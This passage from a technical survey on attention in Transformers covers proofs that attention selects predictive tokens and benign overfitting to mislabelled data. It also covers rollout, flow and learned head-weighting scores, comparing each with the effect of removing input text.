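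The conditions are strict. $K$ and $Q$ must be diagonal, or the data and the starting matrices must line up in a special way. All tokens except the best must have equal scores, and the initial loss must be low. Sheen and colleagues also assume that the direction of $W$ converges.

Training with either one matrix or two would end with all the attention on the best tokens in the training texts. The two versions could still produce different heatmaps on a new text, because a low-rank $W$ ignores some differences between tokens.

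### One training step records how words relate to labels

Most of the proofs so far start with token vectors and a fixed $\theta$, so some tokens already predict the label better than others. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) explains how training can create these differences from random word vectors. In its one-layer network, each word $s$ has a trainable vector $E_s$ that is both its key and its value. Training also adjusts a query $q$, while $\theta$ is a fixed vector of length one.

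Their measure of a word's importance in the data is its signed frequency:

$$a_s=\frac{\text{uses of } s \text{ in positive texts}-\text{uses of } s \text{ in negative texts}}{nT}.$$

Suppose the training data are two positive reviews, "superb film" and "superb plot", and two negative ones, "dull film" and "dull plot". Two of the eight tokens are "superb", so its signed frequency is 2/8 = 0.25. "Dull" has a signed frequency of −0.25, while "film" and "plot" have zero because they appear equally often in positive and negative reviews.

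Wu and colleagues prove that a single step of gradient descent adds these frequencies to the word vectors:

$$E_s^{\text{new}}=E_s^{\text{old}}+\frac{\eta}{2}\,a_s\,\theta+\text{a small error},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The reason is that before training, the attention weights are all close to $1/T$ and the network predicts a probability of about one half for every text. Each use of a word in a positive text then pushes its vector along $\theta$ by about the same amount, and each use in a negative text pushes it back. With a step size of 256, "superb" moves by 32 along $\theta$, "dull" moves by −32, and "film" and "plot" hardly move. The query also hardly changes in this step, so attention does not yet favour any of the words.

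### Attention then selects the predictive words

Wu and colleagues next freeze the word vectors and train only the query, using gradient flow. For this stage, they assume that every text contains exactly one predictive word, which appears only in positive texts or only in negative texts, and that all other words appear equally often in both. The four reviews meet these assumptions.

The token scores now favour the predictive words. "Superb" scores about 32 in the positive reviews, and "dull" scores about the same in the negative ones because the negative label reverses the sign. Wu and colleagues prove that the query grows without limit. If its direction converges, each predictive word gets the highest weight in its text, and the direction is the max-margin solution for the words the query selects.

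The query can't select both "superb" and "dull" by pointing along $\theta$, because the first step moved their vectors in opposite directions. It has to use the random parts of those vectors instead. Extra dimensions help here, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The sum of the starting vectors for "superb" and "dull" therefore has a large dot product with each of them and a small one with "film" and "plot". Wu and colleagues expect the trained query to be close to such a sum.

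The theorem still allows an irrelevant word to tie with the predictive one. Wu and colleagues show that the query can't select every word in every text. They also show that it selects no irrelevant words if selecting only the predictive words gives a clearly larger margin than any other selection.

### A width of about $10^{79}$

The theorem requires a step size and a number of dimensions of at least

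$$\eta\ge4n^2T^2,\qquad d\ge(88\eta^2+111\eta+2)^8.$$

For ten sequences of five tokens, the smallest permitted step size is 10,000, which makes $d$ at least $3.6\times10^{79}$. Even the four two-word reviews require about $1.3\times10^{54}$ dimensions, more than any real network could have.

The result about the first step allows much smaller networks, but its guarantee is weak at ordinary widths. The bound on the error is larger than the effect unless $|a_s|$ exceeds $22\,d^{-1/4}$. For a word that makes up one per cent of tokens and appears only in positive texts, this requires more than $2\times10^{13}$ dimensions. The true error may be much smaller than the bound, so these figures don't show how wide a network needs to be in practice. But the proof can't explain the behaviour of any real network, so the evidence for ordinary networks comes from experiments.

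### The IMDB and Yelp experiments

Wu and colleagues trained all the word vectors, the query and $\theta$ to convergence on film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. They counted Yelp reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive. For each token, they divided the difference between its uses in positive and negative reviews by its total number of uses. Unlike this ratio, the signed frequency also depends on how common the token is.

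The results matched the theory well. Tokens more common in positive reviews had larger products with $\theta$, and tokens strongly associated with either label had larger products with the query, so they received more attention. The pattern also appeared in a network with two attention layers, which reached a loss of around $10^{-5}$, compared with $10^{-1}$ for one layer. Experiments on artificial data with 2,048 tokens gave similar results, even though the texts did not have exactly one predictive word each.

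This is good evidence that attention in small classifiers learns which words go with a label. But Wu and colleagues made the task easier by removing punctuation, common function words, and tokens that appeared fewer than 50 times from the reviews. Mohankumar and colleagues found that punctuation can attract a lot of attention in Yelp reviews, so Wu and colleagues' experiments left out tokens that a heatmap might highlight even though they predict nothing.

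The plots also compare attention with counts from the whole data set, not with a word's effect on the prediction for a particular review. "Brilliant" may be strongly associated with positive reviews, but it means something different in "far from brilliant". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only word frequencies and not the relations between words.

### What carries over to deep models

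The concentration of attention on a few tokens is the part of the theory with the best support in larger networks. Tarzanagh and colleagues trained a 12-head image Transformer on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs. Its attention, averaged over the heads, was spread across the image at first and gradually settled on a few patches as the attention parameters grew. They say these patches have distinctive features that help classification and correspond to the optimal tokens in the theory. Their measurements show that attention became more concentrated, but not that it settled on the most predictive patches.

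The theorems describe which vector a layer selects, but in deep models these vectors are mixtures of tokens. Wu and colleagues conjecture that early layers learn how tokens relate, and that later layers classify the text by the frequencies of the resulting combinations. If so, the last layer's attention could select a highly predictive combination without showing which word in it mattered.

The theory's idea of a single best token also depends on a linear output step. Tarzanagh and colleagues show that attention may need to combine several tokens when a nonlinear network follows it, as in every standard Transformer. They propose a more general max-margin problem for this case. Its solution predicted the trained parameters well in small experiments, but they have not proved that training reaches it.

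Large language models in pretraining also fall far short of the condition $d\ge n$, because they have far more training tokens than dimensions. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred labelled texts could meet it, but the theorem would then guarantee only that some parameters select the best tokens. The bracket networks in an earlier section predicted closing brackets well even though their attention patterns varied widely between runs, so good predictions don't guarantee that training has found a particular pattern.

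### Predictive tokens and faithful heatmaps

Even where the proofs apply, they show that attention selects tokens that predict the label, not that a heatmap is faithful. The two properties coincide under Wu and colleagues' assumption that each text has one predictive word. Deleting "superb" from "superb film" leaves only "film" and lowers the output score from about 32 to about 0, so "superb", which receives nearly all the attention, is also the most important word by leave-one-out.

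Most real reviews contain several predictive words. Suppose "superb" has an attention weight of 0.98 and contributes 3 per unit of weight, while "brilliant" has a weight of 0.02 and contributes 2.9. The score is 2.998, which gives a probability of 0.952 that the review is positive. Deleting "superb" moves all the attention to "brilliant" and lowers the probability only to 0.948. The most predictive word therefore has the highest attention weight, even though the prediction barely depends on that word being in the review.

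Attention can also concentrate on one token when all tokens are equally predictive. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) studied a simplified layer whose attention scores and value vectors are trained together. They prove that under logistic loss, all the attention ends up on the position whose value vector happened to be most useful at the start, even though many spread-out attention patterns would fit equally well. That position gains attention, which makes its value vector change faster, which in turn attracts more attention. With squared error, attention becomes only partly concentrated.

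Varre and colleagues also trained small Transformers on texts in which every token identifies the label by itself. In a network with one layer and one head, replacing a single token could easily reverse the prediction, as they expected if attention concentrated on a few tokens. The effect gradually disappeared as they added heads and layers, because different heads attended to different tokens. A heatmap of the one-head network could therefore identify the token whose replacement would change the prediction. Deleting that token should matter much less, because every remaining token points to the same label.

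## 2024 to 2026: Attention in models that fit wrong labels

If an annotator marks a favourable review as negative, an overparameterised model can learn the wrong label. Researchers call this overfitting benign if the model still predicts well on new texts, and harmful if fitting wrong labels spoils those predictions. An attention layer can overfit benignly by attending to one kind of token in most reviews and to something else in the mislabelled ones.

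### One correct label and one wrong one

Take two training reviews of three tokens each. "Superb, Lisbon, slow" has the correct label, positive. "Superb, Oslo, slow" has the wrong label, negative. Per unit of attention weight, "superb" adds 3 to the output score and "slow" adds −1. Place names normally add nothing, but in fitting the wrong label, training has changed "Oslo" so that it adds −2. Training has also given "Oslo" a very high attention score. (In these made-up numbers, the exponential of the score is 361 for "Oslo", 18 for "superb" and 1 for everything else.)

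| Review | Training label | Weight on "superb" | Weight on the place name | Weight on "slow" | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, Lisbon, slow | positive | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.65 |
| superb, Oslo, slow | negative (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 | −1.76 |
| superb, Madrid, slow | none (new review) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.65 |

The layer fits both labels and gets the new review right, with the same query in all three rows. To single out "Oslo", the query needs a component along that token's key that hardly affects the scores of other tokens. A layer with enough dimensions can memorise many such tokens because their random keys are nearly perpendicular.

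In the proofs, the memorised token is a random vector that never occurs again. Because real words recur, this layer would also misclassify a new review that praised a superb film set in Oslo.

### Fitting wrong labels through attention alone

Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, prove that a pooling layer can overfit benignly when training changes only its attention. They fix the output vector $\theta$ before training so that it separates the two classes. Training therefore cannot turn "Oslo" into a negative token, and the layer can fit a mislabelled text only by attending to a token whose score under $\theta$ already favours the wrong label.

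Each text in their data model has a true label and three kinds of token:

- One signal token, $\mu+\varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the vector for the true class and $\varepsilon$ is random noise.
- A few weak-signal tokens, $\rho\mu+\varepsilon$ with a small $\rho$. One of them uses the vector of the opposite class.
- Noise tokens, which consist of $\varepsilon$ alone.

In the reviews, "superb" would be the signal token, "slow" the weak token for the opposite class, and the place name a noise token. Each occurrence of a token gets its own random noise, so "slow" has a slightly different vector in each review, as it would after an encoder. The layer can therefore attend to "slow" in one review and ignore it in another. A small share of the training labels is flipped at random.

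The outcome depends on the signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt d},$$

which compares the length of the class vector with the typical length of the noise in $d$ dimensions ($\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation in each dimension). With $n$ training texts, the theorem covers two regimes:

- If $\text{SNR}^2$ is much larger than $1/n$, the layer fits the correct labels, ignores the wrong ones and predicts well on new texts.
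- If $\text{SNR}^2$ is much smaller than $1/n$, the layer fits every label, including the wrong ones, and after long enough training it still predicts well on new texts.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem also requires $d\ge n\lVert\mu\rVert^{4/3}$ and $\lVert\mu\rVert\ge\sigma d^{3/8}$. The second condition keeps $\text{SNR}^2$ above about $d^{-1/4}$. Benign overfitting therefore needs $d^{-1/4}$ to be well below $1/n$, so $d$ must be well above $n^4$. With 20 texts, this means well over 160,000 dimensions.

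The theorem does not cover harmful overfitting. Sakamoto and Sato argue informally that it sets in when $\text{SNR}^2$ falls below about $d^{-1/2}$, because chance similarities between noise vectors then outweigh the class signal. They have no result for $\text{SNR}^2$ between $d^{-1/2}$ and $d^{-1/4}$.

### Why fitting comes before generalisation

In the benign regime, the layer fits its training labels early and generalises to new texts much later. Let $s$ be the attention weight on a text's signal token. The text's influence on training is proportional to $s(1-s)$, so it shrinks as $s$ approaches 0 or 1.

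Learning the class signal and memorising a text's own noise both raise $s$ when the text is correctly labelled. When the text is mislabelled, they have opposing effects on $s$, and memorisation has the larger effect if the noise is strong enough. Attention first moves away from the signal token and then settles on the weak token for the opposite class.

A new text shares only the class signal with the training texts, so memorised noise does not help classify it. The attention score of the class signal grows roughly as $n\,\text{SNR}^2\log t$, where $t$ is training time. The growth is logarithmic because each training text's influence fades as the layer fits it. Since $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ is small in this regime, $t$ has to be of order $\exp(1/(n\,\text{SNR}^2))$ before the class signal stands out. This exponential is about 22,000 for $n\,\text{SNR}^2=0.1$ and about 490 million for 0.05. Sakamoto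 and Sato connect the delay to grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

Even a small share of wrong labels can have a large effect, because correctly labelled texts lose influence as the layer fits them. When the layer has nearly finished fitting them, a few mislabelled texts can dominate the next updates. The proof therefore has to follow the attention weights of individual texts throughout training.

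### Experiments with flipped labels

Sakamoto and Sato first trained the layer on artificial data that followed their model, with 20 texts of eight tokens and a flip rate of 20 per cent.

| Dimensions | Length of $\mu$ | $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.87 | harmful overfitting |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | benign overfitting |
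| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 0.8 | 1.0 | wrong labels ignored |

The regimes appear in the predicted order, but the benign run is well outside the theorem's range. The theorem requires at least 160,000 dimensions and $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ far below 1, while the run has 2,000 dimensions and an $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ of 4. Benign overfitting therefore probably occurs in more settings than the proof covers, and the exact boundaries remain untested. In the harmful run, the model attended to pure noise tokens in some mislabelled texts.

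In the same test, a one-layer Transformer, which also has trainable value vectors and a feed-forward network, fitted every label in all three settings, even with the strongest signal. Its test accuracy was 0.49, 0.99 and 1.0. The token that a mislabelled text attended to now depended on the random starting parameters.

For real data, they used pretrained BERT and image Transformers. They trained a new classifier on correct labels, then reset the query and key weights of the last attention layer and retrained only those weights on partly mislabelled data. At a width of 768, they contain about 1.2 million parameters, and the training sets had at most 1,000 examples. The table shows test accuracy in per cent after training on 1,000 examples, with the training loss in brackets.

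| Data set | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 93.9 (0.00) | 91.4 (0.03) | 88.4 (0.14) |
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 96.3 (0.00) | 95.1 (0.12) | 93.2 (0.33) |
| AG News (news topics) | 85.5 (0.00) | 77.6 (0.00) | 69.6 (0.00) |
| TREC (types of question) | 82.8 (0.00) | 78.5 (0.05) | 69.1 (0.12) |

Overfitting is clearly harmful on AG News, where the model fits all the labels and loses 16 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the model fails to fit many of the wrong labels. Sakamoto and Sato consider MNIST closer to benign overfitting, which is reasonable at 10 per cent but less so at 20. The classifier had already learned from up to 10,000 correctly labelled examples, and much of the high accuracy comes from that earlier training.

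### Proofs in which the value vectors also learn

In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) train the output vector $\theta$ together with the query, so the model can learn to associate a noise token such as "Oslo" with a label. Each text has one signal token, and the rest are noise tokens perpendicular to it. They assume that $d$ is at least of order $n^2\log n$, few labels are wrong, and SNR is at least of order $1/\sqrt n$.

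With a suitably large step size, two steps of gradient descent from zero are enough:

1. After the first step, attention is still uniform, but $\theta$ has picked up the class signals and a little of every text's noise. The layer classifies new texts and correctly labelled training texts well, and gets the mislabelled ones wrong.
2. The mislabelled texts now have the largest losses, so they dominate the second step. Their noise tokens gain influence in $\theta$, and the query turns towards those tokens. The layer now fits every training label.

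For two-token texts, the theorem guarantees that the noise token gets at least 97 per cent of the attention in a mislabelled text. It guarantees the signal token only half of the attention in a correctly labelled text. In a simulation with a smaller step size, the model took about 150 steps to fit all the training data, but the order was the same.

Magen and colleagues also study the largest-margin solution, the kind that training favours in the previous section's proofs. This solution overfits benignly above the same SNR threshold. Well below the threshold, with two tokens per text, it fits every training label but misclassifies at least one in sixteen new texts.

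These results seem to contradict Sakamoto and Sato, who find benign overfitting where $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ is small. The difference probably comes from whether $\theta$ is trained. A fixed $\theta$ already maps "superb" to the right label, so the layer only has to learn to select that token, and a weaker signal is enough. When the signal is strong, the same layer leaves the wrong labels unfitted because it can't change which label a noise token supports. Training $\theta$ lets the layer memorise those labels, but when the signal is weak, the layer learns mostly noise.

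| Proof | What training changes | Wrong labels? | Large $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ | Small $n\,\text{SNR}^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakamoto and Sato | attention only | yes | wrong labels ignored | benign, after long training |
| Magen and colleagues | attention and $\theta$ | yes | benign | harmful |

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, place the boundary between benign and harmful overfitting at the same point as Magen and colleagues do. They train separate query, key and value matrices in a simplified image Transformer and describe a feedback loop in which attention to the signal helps the value matrix learn it, which in turn increases attention to the signal. The same loop can also reinforce attention to noise. But all their training labels are correct, so "overfitting" here means memorising noise in the images. Magen and colleagues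 object that only wrong labels can show whether fitting the training data conflicts with generalising, and they are clearly right when the question is what a model attends to in a mislabelled text.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, add label flips to a similar model and report the same boundary. However, they tie the signal token to the label after flipping, so no training text contradicts its label and the layer has no wrong label to memorise. *Trained Transformer Classifiers Generalize and Exhibit Benign Overfitting In-Context* (2024) deals with wrong labels among the examples in a prompt, a different problem because the training data contain none.

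### How many examples a layer can fit exactly

Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, calculate how much data a single head can fit exactly and how much it needs to learn the true pattern. A hidden attention layer generates the training data from random tokens, with random noise added to its attention scores. A second layer, which uses the same matrix for queries and keys, learns to reproduce either the hidden layer's attention weights or its averaged vectors. The results hold in the limit where $d$ and $n$ grow with $n/d^2$ fixed. The paper gives only a proof sketch, but simulations with 100 dimensions closely match the results.

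The largest data set that the layer can fit exactly is called the interpolation threshold. When noise dominates, it is

$$n=\frac{d^2}{2\,(T^2+T-2)}$$

for texts of $T$ tokens, or $d^2/8$ for two tokens. Counting gets most of the way there. The layer's scores depend on a symmetric matrix with about $d^2/2$ free numbers, and each two-token text fixes two of them, so one would expect a limit of $d^2/4$. Using one matrix for queries and keys also rules out negative eigenvalues, which halves the limit. For $d=768$, it comes to about 74,000 two-token texts.

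Without noise, there is also a recovery threshold, the number of training texts above which the layer learns the true pattern perfectly. It depends on the rank of the hidden layer's score matrix. For two tokens, the formula gives a threshold of about $0.05\,d^2$ texts if the rank is 5 per cent of $d$, $0.21\,d^2$ if it is half of $d$, and $0.25\,d^2$ at full rank. Below the threshold, a layer can match the attention weights of every training text exactly and still compute wrong weights for new texts.

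Recovery is never perfect when the data are finite and noisy. If weight decay is weak, test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the layer has just enough freedom to fit the noise, but stronger weight decay removes the peak.

The noise in this theory disturbs attention scores rather than flipping class labels, so the thresholds don't apply directly to mislabelled reviews. The thresholds do suggest that the benign-overfitting proofs cover only a small part of the possible range. At 768 dimensions, the requirement that $d$ exceed $n^4$ allows about five training texts.

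### What a heatmap shows for a memorised example

The proofs do not measure feature importance, so the implication of these results for heatmaps is an inference. In the mislabelled review, "Oslo" has 95 per cent of the attention. Deleting it raises the predicted probability of a positive review from 0.15 to 0.94, so the heatmap is faithful by leave-one-out. The heatmap would correctly show what the model used, but it would mislead anyone who took it as evidence of what makes a review negative, because "Oslo" has nothing to do with whether reviews are favourable.

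The memorised token can also seem like a plausible reason for the wrong label. In Sakamoto and Sato's benign regime, the layer would fit the wrong label by attending to "slow", which is a mild sign of a negative review. A reader who saw "slow" highlighted beside a negative label might be convinced by the explanation and not notice that the label was wrong.

Attention weights may not reveal memorisation. An encoder that mixes tokens can store details peculiar to one review in the vector at "superb", and a feed-forward network after the attention layer can do some of the memorising. The heatmap might then highlight "superb" in a review that the model classifies as negative. If the memorised token depends on the random starting parameters, as in the one-layer Transformer, retraining could also change the heatmap of a mislabelled text without changing the prediction.

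Sakamoto and Sato come close to a direct test on real data in their experiments with BERT, because they know which labels they flipped. But they report losses, accuracies and the size of the largest attention weight, which do not show whether BERT attends to different tokens in mislabelled texts than in correctly labelled ones. A direct test would record the most attended token in each mislabelled text, delete it and check whether the prediction returns to the true label. It would also count how often that token occurs with each label in the rest of the data. If deleting the token usually restores the true label, but the token does not predict the label elsewhere, the inference holds for real text.

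## To 2026: Which attention-based scores predict the effect of removing input

A pooling layer gives each position one weight, so deleting the most attended token is a simple test. A Transformer has many heads and layers, so researchers first need a rule that combines their weights into one score per token. They can then check whether the score predicts the effect of removing the token.

### Rollout and attention flow

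Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two rules that trace attention back through the layers to the input. Both start by averaging the heads of each layer into one grid $W$. A Transformer layer also adds each position's old vector to the output of the attention step, so part of every vector stays where it was. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by reserving half of the weight for the position itself:

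$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first rule, attention rollout, multiplies these adjusted grids layer by layer.

Take a two-layer model that reads "dreadful film" and makes its prediction at "film". Each row below holds the weights that one position gives to "dreadful" and "film" (the numbers are made up):

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

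After the adjustment, rollout gives

$$A_2A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.15&0.85\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.45&0.55\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.81&0.19\\0.52&0.48\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom row shows the result at the position of "film". The last layer alone gives "dreadful" 30 per cent of the attention, but rollout gives it 52 per cent, because the first layer had already mixed much of "dreadful" into the vector at "film". *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains each entry as a sum over paths. Two paths lead from "dreadful" to the final vector at "film". One crosses to "film" in the first layer and contributes $0.85\times0.45=0.38$, and the other crosses in the second and contributes $0.15\times0.9=0.14$.

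The second rule, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities, so a path can carry no more than its narrowest pipe allows. In the example, "dreadful" gets $0.15+0.45=0.60$ and "film" gets $0.10+0.55=0.65$. The scores don't sum to one because each token's flow is calculated separately. Flow ranks "film" first, whereas rollout ranks "dreadful" first, although both use the same weights.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the rules on a small Transformer with six layers of eight heads each. The model reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural, with 96 per cent accuracy. They replaced each token in turn with an "unknown" marker and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and two measures of importance, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

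| Score | Replacing tokens, first layer | Replacing tokens, last layer | Gradients, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.61 |

In this model's last layer, rollout and flow are far better than raw attention. But the raw weights of the first layer, where the tokens have not yet mixed, do almost as well as rollout through all six layers (0.69 against 0.71), and they take less computation.

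The gain was also much smaller in a pretrained model. For DistilBERT on film reviews, the last-layer correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge that their rules rest on many simplifying assumptions. One is that a token's influence is proportional to the attention weight it receives, but a token with a short value vector has less influence than its weight suggests.

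### Combining attention with gradients

Like the raw weights, rollout scores can't show whether a word supports a positive label or a negative one.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this by adding gradients to the layer-by-layer calculation. It passes the output score backwards through the network to give every head in every layer a relevance score. It then combines these scores with the gradient for the chosen class and removes negative contributions at each step. In sentiment classification, a head that pushes towards "negative" therefore drops out of the explanation for "positive".

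The paper also objects that Abnar and Zuidema compared their rules only with raw attention and never tested them on benchmarks that define relevance independently of the model. This criticism is fair, though a benchmark of human annotations would measure only plausibility. Adding gradients also loses the main practical advantage of attention weights, which is that the model has already computed them.

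### Mean, maximum and rollout scores in language models

Abnar and Zuidema used an encoder in which every position can attend to every other. They warned that attention rollout and attention flow favour early tokens in models that generate text, where no position can attend to later ones.

Suppose a text has two tokens and the second divides its attention equally between them in every layer. After the adjustment for the residual connection, the second position keeps 0.75 of its weight and passes 0.25 to the first in each layer. The first position can attend only to itself, so it passes no weight back. The second token's rollout score is $0.75^2=0.56$ after two layers and 0.0001 after 32. The mean and maximum weights of both tokens are still 0.5.

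Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared these scores on current language models in *Surrogate Fidelity*. They asked whether measurements on an open model can explain a closed one, and used eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They could read attention weights in only five: four Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For each sentence of a prompt, they computed three scores from the attention at the final position: the mean and the maximum over all heads and layers, and rollout.

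The mean and the maximum correlated with each other, with $r^2$ between 0.67 and 0.96. Rollout correlated with neither, and its $r^2$ was never above 0.054. The drift towards early tokens probably explains this, since Chlenski and colleagues multiply the grids without correcting for it. A claim that "attention" highlights a sentence in a prompt therefore means little unless the writer names the rule that produced the score.

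They next removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and reran the model. The main test used 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages, with 27,516 removals in all. They measured the effect as the change in the log-odds of "true" over "false". The table gives the median $r^2$ between pairs of open models.

| Comparison between two open models | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Mean attention in both | 0.904 |
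| Maximum attention in both | 0.859 |
| Rollout in both | 0.861 |
| Removal effects in both | 0.399 |
| Mean attention in one, removal effects in the other | 0.005 |
| Maximum attention in one, removal effects in the other | 0.003 |
| Rollout in one, removal effects in the other | 0.003 |

Two models can thus have nearly the same attention scores and still respond quite differently when a sentence is removed. Even the smallest Qwen model, whose predictions did not closely match any other model's, attended to the same sentences as the larger Qwen models. Removing a sentence moved the models' final vectors by similar distances ($r^2=0.84$), but whether the move favoured "true" or "false" was much less consistent across models ($r^2=0.20$).

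The gap was wider for single words, where models still agreed well on mean attention ($r^2=0.80$) but agreement on removal effects fell to 0.17. Across seven test settings, attention predicted removal effects with a median $r^2$ between 0.001 and 0.053.

Attention's very poor results here are partly due to the comparison itself. The change in log-odds has a sign and attention weights don't, a mismatch that also affected Serrano and Smith's removal test. If a model attends heavily to one sentence that supports "true" and another that supports "false", its attention weights correctly identify both as important but have almost no correlation with the signed effects.

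The last three rows also pair one model's attention with another model's removal effects, but the models' attention scores are similar enough to limit how much this matters. Attention scores from two models have a correlation of 0.95, and one model's attention has a correlation of 0.07 with the other's removal effects, so a model's own attention could explain at most about 14 per cent of the variation in its signed effects.

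Removing text from an open model's input predicted which text mattered to a closed model better than reading the open model's attention did. Removal tests on Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters identified the passage sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o in 82 per cent of the prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer. Chance would give 29 per cent and a count of shared words 63 per cent. On the remaining prompts, Qwen reached only 47 per cent.

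### Learning how much to trust each head

Averaging over heads gives every head the same weight, even when some are more informative than others. In an example from *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), a model reads a report on an American football game and answers a question about a player's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 attends to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the distances of his three field goals, while two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

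Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, where $\ell$ is the layer and $h$ the head. The score of a piece of text $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s),$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total attention that the head gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the answer. AT2 learns the coefficients from removals:

1. It takes 2,000 training examples, each with a prompt and the model's own response.
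2. For each example it makes 32 random removals. Each token of the text under study has a 50 per cent chance of disappearing, and the method hides it by blocking all attention to it in every layer.
3. It records how probable the original response remains after each removal.
4. It adjusts the coefficients until the summed scores of the tokens that are left correlate as closely as possible with those probabilities, on a logit scale.

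Suppose one head gives two sentences weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, so their average weights are 0.45 and 0.55. If removing the first sentence lowers the logit by 4 and removing the second lowers it by 1, then coefficients of 5 for the first head and 0 for the second reproduce both effects exactly. The learned score correctly ranks the first sentence higher, while the average gets the order wrong. The same coefficients are then used for any new text.

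Training takes about 64,000 forward passes (runs of the model over a text). Each new attribution then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even when the software has to recompute the attention weights. The usual alternative fits a separate set of removal effects for every response, which takes at least 32 passes for similar accuracy. Training therefore requires less total computation than the alternative after about 2,000 attributions.

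Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, using news summaries and three sets of questions about documents. They also tested whether AT2 could trace the final answers of a reasoning model, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, back to its intermediate reasoning. They measured how much the response's log-probability fell when they removed the five highest-scoring pieces of text, and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing text at random.

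AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients, and it matched the per-response method run with a substantial number of removals. Its advantage over averaging was especially clear in Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. Coefficients from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those from the task at hand. On questions that require two passages out of many, dropping passages with low AT2 scores improved the model's answers more than pruning by averaged attention did.

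This result is compatible with the poor performance of averaged attention in Chlenski and colleagues' study, because the useful information is in only some heads and averaging over all of them obscures it. AT2 also avoids the problem with signs, because it predicts the probability of the model's own response, and text that supports the response always counts in the same direction.

Surplus parameters are not behind the success either. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so the method fits 1,024 coefficients to about 64,000 measurements.

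However, AT2's scores predict the effect of removing text because they were trained on the effects of removal, and the heads to rely on could not have been identified from the attention weights alone. The method also removes text by blocking attention to it. This is a natural choice for a Transformer, but it may favour a score made of attention weights more than deleting the words and closing the gap would.

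*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) extends the idea to models that reason about images. For each region of an image, it averages the attention from a span of the model's reasoning, separately for every head. A model with 32 layers of 36 heads gives 1,152 numbers per region, and a trained estimator uses them to predict the effect of blocking attention to that region. The training examples include only questions that the model answered correctly, so the estimator might be less reliable on wrong answers, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

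### Changing attention in a working language model

Researchers can also test attention by keeping the text fixed, changing the attention weights and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, as Jain and Wallace did for pooling layers.

Dangal and Shakya added a constant of up to 2 to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation token, in every head and layer. Adding 2 multiplies a token's attention weight by 7.4 before normalisation.

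The reported rise of 16 to 24 per cent is relative, and the absolute rise is small. For such tokens five positions back, the average weight went from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, another language model, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller Llama model. Dangal and Shakya checked the rise only at that distance, but their main question was about tokens 40 to 90 positions back. A lack of effect there could mean that attention doesn't matter or that the weights on those tokens never rose.

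The change affected OPT-1.3B but not GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model. OPT-1.3B's performance improved by up to 2.8 percentage points at short distances and worsened by up to 1.5 points at longer ones, so the net effect was about zero. The change may have harmed the larger Llama model.

Inserting a comma at a clause boundary helped more than increasing attention to existing punctuation. Eighty tokens back, an inserted comma worsened GPT-2's predictions about a quarter as much as a random word did. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens affect predictions more through what their vectors contain than through how much attention they receive. This is plausible, but they inserted the random words at random positions, so part of the difference may come from position.

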